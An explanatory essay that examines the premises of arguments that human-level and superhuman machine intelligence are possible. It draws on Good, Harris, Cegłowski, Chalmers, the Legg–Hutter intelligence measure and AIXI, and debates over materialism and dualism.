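# Is human-level and superhuman machine intelligence possible? The premises and the evidence for them

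## The argument and its premises

Artificial intelligence research has long had two aims, to build a machine that can do the intellectual work of a person and to build one that can do it far better. Whether either is possible depends partly on engineering and partly on what minds are. The usual argument that both are possible starts from the premise that human intelligence comes from the brain, a physical object that works by physical processes. An artificial system could do what those processes do. Nothing indicates that the human brain is the most intelligent system that nature allows, so an artificial system could also do better, and people could build one. Every step has opponents. Some believe in a soul, some think that no computer can calculate what the brain does, some doubt that there is much room above the human level, and some accept the other steps but doubt that engineers will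 manage to build such a system.

### Good, Harris and Cegłowski

The statistician Irving John Good gave the best-known early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage sometimes leave out this condition.

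Good wrote only briefly about whether a machine could match a human brain. He expected the first one that did to use a very large artificial neural network, and estimated that the crude approach of simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He wrote more about surpassing human intelligence. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there is no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good accepted the economic point, but replied that if people could build such a machine, it seemed fairly probable that "at double the cost" it could be ultraintelligent.

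The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris brought the argument to a mass audience in a 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Harris said that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible must find something wrong with one of three assumptions: intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, people will continue to improve their intelligent machines, and people are not at or near the peak of intelligence. The first assumption makes thought physical and implies that systems other than brains could do the same processing. Harris had made this implication explicit a year earlier in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), arguing that matter inside human heads has achieved general intelligence and that there is no reason to believe a digital computer could not. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the think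 tank Future of Life Institute, supports the implication in much the same way, by pointing out that machines also consist of matter.

The longest list of premises comes from an opponent of the argument, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on his website, Idle Words, he listed six premises that he thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom needed for a book of the same name, in order to attack the conclusion. (The technology writer Kevin Kelly later did something similar with a different list.) Cegłowski raised no major objection to the early premises, and said most people would easily accept that the brain is ordinary matter. Most of his objections were to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity and to the motives that Bostrom's argument gives machines.

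| | Good | Harris | Cegłowski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | The brain is a complex communication and control system | Intelligence is information processing in physical systems | 1. Thinking minds exist. 2. The brain is an ordinary configuration of matter |
| Reproducibility | A very large artificial neural network could do a brain's work | Part of the same assumption | Electronic components could emulate the brain's behaviour (also in 2) |
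| Non-optimality | At double the cost, a human-level machine could probably be ultraintelligent | People are nowhere near a peak of intelligence | 3. The space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps it at the human level |
| Buildability | More probable than not within the twentieth century | People will continue to improve their machines | 4. Computers can become smaller and faster by several more factors of ten |
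| What happens next | Machines that design machines set off an intelligence explosion | Machines smarter than people begin to improve themselves | 5. An artificial mind works at electronic speed. 6. It wants to improve itself, and does so over and over |

The claims in the bottom row are about what happens after the first such machine exists. They matter a great deal for how fast and how dangerous later developments would be, but a superintelligent machine could be possible even if they were all false.

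### The four premises

The other rows give the premises the lists share. The materialism (or physicalism) premise is that physical processes alone produce human intelligence. The reproducibility premise is that an artificial system can achieve what those processes achieve.

In most versions the artificial system is a digital computer, which makes the premise a stronger claim. A result is computable if it can be worked out by following a definite procedure step by step, as in long division. An ordinary computer can follow any such procedure, given enough memory and time. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain is physical but denies that everything it does is computable. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) replies in *The Singularity* that an artificial system might then use the same non-computable physics as the brain. If Penrose is right, the premise fails for digital computers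 but may hold for other kinds of machines.

The non-optimality premise is that human intelligence is well below the highest level that physics and the nature of the tasks allow. Cegłowski makes the weaker claim that intelligence is not capped at the human level, which leaves open how much higher the limit is. He says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people, or sixty thousand times as smart. A machine twice as smart as people would be remarkable, but perhaps not a superintelligence.

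The last premise, buildability, is that people can make such a system with knowledge, resources and time they can obtain. Harris's assumption that people will keep improving their machines is close to this premise but does not guarantee it. Harris holds that any rate of progress is enough to get there eventually, but that is true only if the total gain is large enough. Chalmers describes a pattern of shrinking gains, where a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation of machines, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would keep increasing, but the total gain would level off at about 21%.

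### Possible, buildable, and due by a certain date

People who say that superintelligence is coming often combine claims that need different support. The most modest claim is that such a machine is possible in principle. The usual argument for this relies on materialism and reproducibility for a human-level machine, and also on non-optimality for superintelligence. The claim that people can build the machine also needs the buildability premise, and someone could accept the first three premises without accepting this one. For example, evolution may have needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck to produce human intelligence, a possibility that Chalmers mentions but thinks unlikely.

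A dated forecast needs more than the four premises. The forecaster has to know roughly how much work is left and how fast it is going, and has to assume that nobody stops it. Chalmers, who argues for each step, builds these conditions into the premises. He says there will be AI as intelligent as people "before long", by which he means within centuries. "Soon after", meaning within decades, there will be AI more intelligent than any person, and then AI far beyond that. All of this holds only in the absence of what he calls defeaters, which are disasters, a lack of inclination to build the machines, or active prevention. Harris claims in the talk that superintelligence will arrive unless something destroys civilisation first, but gives no date and treats the timing as irrelevant.

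The distinction matters because early forecasts that gave dates have a poor record. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by 2000. Chalmers also cites the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1996 predicted a "singularity", roughly Good's explosion, by 2021 and later marked the article as obsolete. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. A missed date is evidence against the forecaster's method, such as extrapolating hardware trends, but has little bearing on whether the machine is possible.

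A success would be far more informative, because a machine that matched people would show that human-level machine intelligence is both possible and buildable, whatever minds turn out to be. Materialism could still be false, since, as Chalmers notes, it might be possible to emulate any nonphysical processes in the brain too. So refuting one of the four premises would undermine the usual argument for the conclusion, but would not by itself show that the conclusion is false.

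### Intelligence as performance

The argument also depends on its definition of "intelligence", which is how well a system performs tasks, whatever it does or does not experience. Chalmers stipulates that the measure of intelligence is behaviour alone, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. He reasons that a system with superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise set aside consciousness and human-like "intentionality", or having thoughts that are about something. They give the example of a chess program, which pursues its goal effectively, presumably without being aware of it.

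There is a mathematical version of this idea. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, take their bearings from the Legg–Hutter score, which measures intelligence as average performance across all computable tasks. For an agent π, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable task μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each additional bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count for most. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is itself not computable. Its use is conceptual: it puts all agents on one continuous scale, on which the human level is a point like any other.

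Cegłowski doubts that any such scale captures what people mean by intelligence. He argues that we can define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity that a designer can maximise, and the human level could be a trade-off among competing goods. For people who share this doubt, Chalmers restates Good's argument without the word "intelligence". His version starts with a specific ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of the same ability. Programming may be one. If people can create systems that program better than they do, and enough improvement in programming also improves another ability that people care about, such as a kind of reasoning, then both abilities could grow explosively. Each such correlation needs its own evidence, however, and Chalmers finds the link to doing science more plausible than the link to being happy.

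### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Genewein and colleagues use the term, is a machine about as capable as the median person across most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several rival definitions, including a machine that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, and one that matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters who agree about the technology could give very different dates for AGI if they chose different definitions from that list. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and adapts human psychological tests in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception. On that scale, the language model GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory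 storage an especially weak area.

People use the term "AGI" loosely in public statements. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article from the same month, observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that by others current systems still lack essential faculties. The term is loose partly because a system's generality is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, whereas the first large language models could attempt many kinds of task but were barely articulate.

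Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but authors differ widely on how much more capable it must be. Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", which he equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence, or ASI, as a machine that reliably outperforms an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and finishes about ten times sooner. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, so they can't build a superintelligence of their own to solve the problem.

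These two bars require very different things. To pass the DeepMind test, a machine must do the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work in about a year. It might do so through numbers and speed, because Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Chalmers's bar concerns the quality of a mind, and he does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. No number of mice, however well organised, could do a physicist's work, and a million copies of a good physicist might similarly fall short of AI++. Harris sets a permissive bar. He counts a machine as superintelligent even if it is no smarter than a team of university researchers, provided it thinks a million times faster and so does 20,000 years of their work in a week.

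### Units of computation

Arguments about whether human-level or superhuman machine intelligence can be built often depend on amounts of computing, which are measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does each second. A computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, a million billion operations a second, does nearly 10^20 FLOP in a day. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^20 is five orders of magnitude more than 10^15.

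Better software can do the same job with fewer operations, so researchers also speak of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly rates. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending on hardware rises about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much this would increase intelligence. Capabilities might grow exponentially along with effective compute, linearly, or at some rate in between.

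## The case that superhuman machine intelligence is possible

Chalmers gives the fullest version of the case and splits it into two arguments, one for machines of ordinary human intelligence and one for machines that surpass it. The split matters because a method that lets engineers reach human-level intelligence may not help them go further.

### Emulating a brain

To emulate a system, in Chalmers's usage, is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His emulation argument has three premises:

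1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI of at least average human intelligence.

A "machine" here is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and Chalmers sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. A critic of this premise has to find something the brain does that no mechanism could do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to do this in 1961 using Gödel's theorem, according to which any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas thought that people can see the truth of such statements and are therefore more than machines. A follower of Descartes could instead hold that a nonphysical mind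 steers the brain. This is a much stronger claim than dualism about consciousness, since someone who thinks that experience is nonphysical but has no effect on behaviour can accept all three premises. Even a mind that steers the brain would block the argument only if nobody could emulate it or create one artificially. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism but finds little evidence for this strong form, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

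The second premise has two supports. The first is that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as desired, and simulating all the microphysics of a brain would emulate the brain. The general claim that a universal computer can simulate any physical process as closely as desired is called the physical Church–Turing thesis. Genewein and colleagues describe a version of it as a widely accepted, though not undisputed, conjecture. The second support is that advances in biology and computing have steadily made people better at understanding and simulating living systems. Simulating every particle in a brain might be possible in principle but require far too much computation, so the words "before long" in the premise rest on the hope that a much coarser simulation will be enough.

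Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, argued in a symposium on Chalmers's paper that the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate soon. Chalmers replied that his timetable allows centuries for the work. He thinks it more than likely that by the end of this century people will be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and the way they change. He allows a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

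Other critics of the second premise deny that a computer could reproduce what the brain does. One example is Penrose's argument, discussed earlier along with the reply that an artificial system might use the same non-computable physics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that the brain does not work by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replies that the brain may still be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units, which people could build.

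The third premise is the easiest to defend, because an emulation by definition reproduces human behaviour and the argument measures intelligence by behaviour alone. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might have no mind. They may be right, but the premise does not require one. In the symposium, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield worried that a simulated brain would lack understanding, and other contributors worried that it would lack a body and a culture. Chalmers answers that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can simulate those too, though with more effort. He answers Greenfield by running the same argument with "understanding" in place of "intelligence", since a process that produces human-level understanding in a brain can be emulated like any other.

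One advantage of this argument is that it doesn't require anyone to know how intelligence works. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a superhuman system would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replies that brute-force emulation could reach the human level with little theory, and that the theory could come later, from experiments on the emulation. He also argues that human-level machine intelligence is possible because evolution produced human intelligence, but he now relies mainly on the emulation argument.

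The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard an early version of Chalmers's argument as a talk and attacked it in 2009 on the blog Rationally Speaking. He complained that Chalmers never defined his terms, offered no positive reasons for his premises, and attached the phrase "absent defeaters" to every line, so that the argument came to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". The published paper answers most of these complaints. It defines its terms, gives reasons for its premises, and restricts defeaters to things that stop intelligent beings from using a capacity they already have, so the argument fails if people turn out to lack the capacity. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because Chalmers concedes that a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of capacity. Definitions cannot answer Pigliucci's other objection. He doubted that human intelligence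 is algorithmic in the way computer programs are, though he agreed that a physical brain produces it.

### Going beyond the human level

An emulation of an average person would have average intelligence, though it might think faster. To argue that machines could go beyond human intelligence, Chalmers defines a method of making intelligent systems as extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend it, and the result will be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Given this definition, he says, the only real question is whether the method that first produces AI will be extendible.

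Some methods of creating human-level intelligence cannot readily be extended to create greater intelligence. The standard method is biological reproduction, and Chalmers points out that better sex does not produce more intelligent children, though genetic engineering might change this. Plain brain emulation is also limited, because making an accurate emulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain. With machine learning, engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Handwritten programs and programs evolved through artificial selection can also be improved. Recent progress fits this pattern, as Genewein and colleagues attribute the success of current AI to training ever larger models on more data with more computing power.

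Emulation could still help indirectly. Researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, alter them, or study them to learn how thinking works. Any of these might lead to an extendible method. So Chalmers needs only the weaker claim that AI will come from an extendible method or from a method that soon leads to one. He thinks both are likely.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers agrees, but says that this step needs only a small, finite extension. That extension must still cover the distance from an average person to the most intelligent one, and his definition of "extendible" does not guarantee that it will. A method might be easy to improve for a while and then stall partway. The further step from AI+ to superintelligence depends on whether more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing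 their successors, not on any single method.

Chalmers says an opponent could object in two ways. First, humans may be at a limit of intelligence, either because no system could be more intelligent or because they are at a local peak, from which no easy path leads to anything better. Second, more intelligent systems may be possible, but humans may be able to create intelligence only up to their own level. He finds neither objection very plausible, but does not claim to have ruled them out. Against the local peak, he argues that intelligence can vary in so many ways that some path probably leads upward, and that designers can jump to a promising design some distance away, whereas evolution had to take small steps.

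In general terms, the second escape looks like a strange coincidence. It looks less strange for a method that learns from human examples, because the examples might keep the method near the level of the people who produced them. Genewein and colleagues think machines will probably go further, but expect that this will require training on more than human-generated data.

### Why the ceiling should not be at the human level

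Cegłowski, though a critic of the larger argument, uses an analogy to argue against the first escape. Someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution could not produce motorcycles directly. It first had to produce people, who then built them. Similarly, there may be minds far more intelligent than human ones that evolution on Earth could never produce but people could build.

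The analogy is good evidence that evolution's best design need not be the best that physics allows. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because speed is a single quantity, engineers understand what produces it, and the motorcycle exists. Cegłowski himself says that where the limit on intelligence lies is an empirical question that nobody knows how to answer.

Chalmers would find it extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting the vast range of possible computations. Even McDermott, who doubts that superintelligence is possible, grants that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued for a ceiling on the grounds that ordinary computers cannot create machines of a higher computational class, meaning machines that solve problems no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replies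 that if human thought is computable, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, so intelligence can vary greatly within it. He nevertheless admits that he has no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible.

A more concrete reason is that digital systems have advantages over biological ones. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow as computers improve.

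| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A language model can take in several books in seconds |
| Internal processing speed | More computing makes each step of thought faster, or lets more steps run side by side |
| Working memory and memorisation | Current systems already memorise large parts of the internet |
| Substrate independence | A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running |
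| Lossless replication | Operators can copy a system along with everything it has learned, and can pause, store and restart the copies |
| Sharing of experience | One copy can learn from what happened to another, and identical copies can pool the learning signal itself |

People gain from better computers too, but they cannot add working memory to their own brains or pass on a skill by copying it. Genewein and colleagues conclude that machine intelligence is unlikely to level off at or near the human level, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". The qualification matters because most of the table concerns speed, memory and numbers, and running more copies of a system does not make any one copy more intelligent. But they also describe millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, and find it hard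 to argue that these would not amount to superintelligence. Chalmers does not count speed and numbers as intelligence, but he similarly concedes that a being that could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

Digital machines also have disadvantages. Analog computation, which uses continuous physical quantities, could in principle be more energy-efficient. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can communicate only slowly, and that machines with fast connections may never need such models and so may never develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give machines some grasp of human abstractions, but they leave open whether it gives them enough.

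### The Legg–Hutter scale and AIXI

All of this treats intelligence as a matter of degree. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to make this idea exact in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists and found that their common core was "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula, given earlier, expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

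In it, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game, test or problem fits this format, since success depends only on when the environment gives rewards. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that no single environment can outweigh the rest. A random environment counts as computable if its probabilities can be computed.

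There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) in the score applies the same preference by giving less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe.

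The resulting ranking is mostly sensible. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, also scores very low because it performs superbly in one fairly complex environment but is useless in the others. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher than Deep Blue, and it improves if it remembers more history or looks further ahead. Legg and Hutter are unsure where people rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but human brains are specialised for the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

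In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* described AIXI, an ideal agent that has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. AIXI starts by assuming it could be in any computable environment, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it updates these probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected total reward over all possible futures. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because an action that reveals something useful leads to more reward later. Other agents can do better in particular environments, but none has a higher average across all environments when simpler ones are given more weight, which is how the Legg–Hutter score is calculated.

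No computer can run AIXI, because K is not computable. Hutter also constructed a version that a computer could run. It outperforms any other agent whose program is at most l bits long and which takes at most t steps per decision, but it needs on the order of t · 2^l steps per decision. For programs of only 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence of text, 2^l is about 10^301. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but more a theory or definition than an algorithm. The score is also hard to measure because K is not computable, and Legg and Veness could only approximate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

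The weights are the weakest part of the theory. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on which universal Turing machine, an idealised computer, runs the programs, because the length of the shortest program varies between machines. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, and Legg and Hutter considered this harmless. But each extra bit halves a weight, so a 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of up to 2^100. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky choice of machine makes AIXI misbehave drastically, and concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". *Embedded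 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI may then never settle on the best behaviour, even in a computable environment, although extra exploration can alleviate the problem.

The definition still provides a coherent notion of general intelligence in which humans have no special status. For any choice of reference machine, the mathematics defines a best possible agent, and nothing in the definition implies that people come close to it. The phrase "more intelligent than a human" is therefore meaningful. How far people fall short of the best possible agent depends on the reference machine. A machine that scored higher than a person would not necessarily be superintelligent, since it might earn that score in abstract environments that nobody cares about.

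The theory also gives little reason to think that practical machines can move up the scale. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing, but that brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. They see a more hopeful link between the theory and practical machines in how companies train language models, because learning to predict enormous amounts of text resembles the predictive half of AIXI, and developers can add planning on top. They call the arguments from this resemblance "neither complete nor conclusive".

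### The reply to Cegłowski

Cegłowski used the cheetah to concede that there is room for intelligence above the human level, but he went on to give reasons for doubting that real machines would reach it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, answered him point by point in its 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. Much of the exchange is about motives and danger, but several of MIRI's answers bear on what is possible.

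MIRI argues that some abilities are plainly general, in reply to the complaint that "general intelligence" is too vague a term to support an argument. People are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines. Early humans built none of these things, so the abilities involved must have evolved for other purposes, and the brain has no separate module for marine engineering. This is a good answer to the charge that generality is an illusion, but it does not show that generality can increase without limit.

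Cegłowski also observed that he could not find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he was the greatest neurosurgeon in history. Brains are too interconnected for that, and artificial minds may be too. MIRI answers that people and machines could obviously differ here. A person who discovered a better way to build neurons could not install it, whereas an AI system that found a faster way to do arithmetic could patch itself and restart. But this is an easy case, because faster arithmetic doesn't change what the system computes. Cegłowski's worry was about improving the thinking itself, in systems that are opaque even to the people who train them. MIRI gives a better example, an improved learning algorithm, which would help a system in every new subject it studied. Researchers can replace a learning algorithm without understanding the network that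 the old one produced, though they may have to train a new network.

MIRI's reply to Cegłowski's argument about current technology is less substantial. Cegłowski said that AI was succeeding by training relatively simple networks on huge amounts of data, which left little for a machine to redesign. MIRI said that this might or might not be true, and that its concern did not depend on superhuman systems being imminent.

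Human beings need years of contact with the world before they can think well, and Cegłowski expects that a machine would also need a long upbringing, because it too would have to learn from people and events. MIRI points to AlphaGo, which was about two years old when it beat the 33-year-old Go champion Lee Sedol, and guesses that the two had played about the same number of games. That guess is far too low for AlphaGo, which played millions of games against itself. The example shows that a machine can fit a great deal of practice into a short time, but not that it learns as much from each game as a person does.

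MIRI gives a medical example of the same point. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations. Britain's National Health Service has about that many every 3.6 hours, so a system that learned from a year of its records would have the equivalent of some 50,000 years of a doctor's experience. Pooling records gives a system more experience than one doctor could gain in a lifetime, but it can teach only the lessons that the records contain. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching someone else's decisions can be insufficient for learning to make one's own, and that experiments nobody can simulate accurately must still run in real time.

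Cegłowski's last relevant objection is that intelligence belongs to civilisations more than to individuals. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he argues, they would need centuries to make a microchip. MIRI thinks this counts in favour of machines, because they can form a society more easily than people can. It imagines a server farm with an Einstein on every blade, each starting with humanity's accumulated knowledge and immediately learning whatever the others discover. Copying would remove the years of schooling and recruitment that limit human institutions. But human groups also benefit from having members who know and try different things, and Genewein and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a crowd of near-identical systems can get the same benefit.

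## Objections from the soul, consciousness and understanding

The arguments so far assume that the brain works by physical processes alone. Many people reject that assumption because they believe in a soul. Others accept it but deny that a computer program could ever understand or feel anything. Many arguments from both groups are about whether a machine would have a soul, understanding or feelings, and leave open what it could do. Writers still often count both groups as opponents of machine intelligence.

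### The case for materialism

The main philosophical argument for materialism is about causes. Its central principle, the causal closure of physics, is that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. (Where physics allows for chance, the physical causes fix the probabilities.) The argument has three premises:

1. Mental events, such as decisions, cause bodily movements.
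2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Bodily movements do not routinely have two separate causes, each sufficient on its own.

Suppose someone decides to raise a hand and the hand goes up. By the second premise, activity in nerves and muscles was enough to raise it. If the decision also raised it, and the movement did not have two complete causes, the decision must be part of the physical activity.

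The evidence for closure is that biologists have found only ordinary chemistry and electricity in nerve cells, and no special force of life or mind. But nobody has measured every force at work in a living brain, so the principle is an extrapolation from what scientists have observed.

Brain damage and drugs provide more direct evidence that the mind depends on the brain, for reasoning as well as sensation. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a patient with epilepsy, who afterwards could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. Injury to part of the left parietal lobe can ruin a person's arithmetic while largely sparing other abilities. General anaesthetics switch off consciousness.

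Dualists, who hold that the mind is not wholly physical, traditionally answer the evidence that brain damage disrupts thought by noting that a pianist also plays badly on a broken piano. The philosopher Edward Feser (2017) gives a more careful reply, drawn from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. On this view, a human being is a single substance with both bodily and non-bodily operations. The intellect needs sensation and imagination, which are bodily, so brain damage should disrupt thought. Feser describes death as a "full body amputation", after which the intellect survives but cannot do much. His view is compatible with the medical evidence, but materialism still has some advantage because it predicts that thought will depend on the brain in every detail, whereas Feser's view only allows for this dependence.

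In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the latest in the series, 51.9% of the 1,733 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned toward physicalism about the mind, and 32.1% accepted or leaned toward non-physicalism, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the true figures may differ somewhat. According to *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021), about three quarters of the non-physicalists were dualists and the rest were panpsychists, who think that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Many of the non-physicalists presumably reject physicalism because of consciousness alone, so the share of philosophers who think that something non-physical steers the body is probably well below a third, but the survey had no question about that.

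### Dualists who accept closure and dualists who reject it

Interactive dualists reject the second premise. René Descartes held that an immaterial mind moves the body through the brain. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how something with no size or surface could push anything, and critics have repeated the question ever since. A modern dualist can fairly answer that physics already has basic laws with no known mechanism beneath them, and a law connecting minds with brains could be another. Conservation of energy does not rule out this interaction, because it holds for systems that nothing outside acts on, and the dispute is about whether something outside acts on the brain.

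Interaction also has an argument in its favour. If pain had no effect on the body, it would play no part in making anyone say "that hurts", which is hard to believe.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield thought his operations on awake patients had given him evidence for a mind separate from the brain. He stimulated their brains with an electrode to find out which areas he must not cut. The current could make a patient move, hear music or relive a memory, but in *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975) Penfield reported that it never made anyone believe or decide something. Later work weakens this evidence. In 2009 the neuroscientist Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of awake patients, and some reported a strong desire to move. With a stronger current, some believed they had moved when they had not. A desire to move is much simpler than a considered decision, but it is more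 than a muscle movement.

Other dualists, the epiphenomenalists, keep closure and reject the first premise. They think that experience has no effect on behaviour, so they can accept Chalmers's emulation argument and, for the same reason, superintelligence. If physical processes in the brain are enough to produce a written proof, an artificial system that performed the same functions would produce the same proof.

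A dispute between Chalmers and the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows that doubts about consciousness need not matter much to whether machine intelligence is possible. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the preface to the symposium on Chalmers's paper, explains that Chalmers holds a "further fact" view of consciousness, on which it is an open question whether a brain uploaded to a computer would be conscious. Dennett replied that Chalmers's own work on gradually replacing a brain's neurons shows this view to be unfounded. They could disagree about this and still agree about what the uploaded brain would do.

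### Ross and Feser on addition

The philosopher James Ross developed an argument against materialism that concerns reasoning and does not mention experience. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, reduces it to a short syllogism, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Formal thinking, such as adding or deducing, is always determinate.
2. Physical processes are never determinate.
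3. So formal thinking is not a physical process.

A process is determinate in this sense if there is a fact about exactly which function it carries out, which excludes every incompatible function.

*Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Ross 1992) supports the second premise with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who defined a function called "quus". If x and y are both below 57, x quus y is x + y, and otherwise it is 5. If a calculator has only ever handled numbers below 57, every answer it has given fits quus as well as it fits plus. Trying larger numbers rules out quus but not every rival, because someone can always define another function that differs from addition only for numbers the calculator will not reach before it wears out. Ross thinks that opening up the calculator does not help, because its innermost mechanism will also fit more than one function. He concludes that the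 calculator never adds but only simulates addition, much as a puppet simulates walking.

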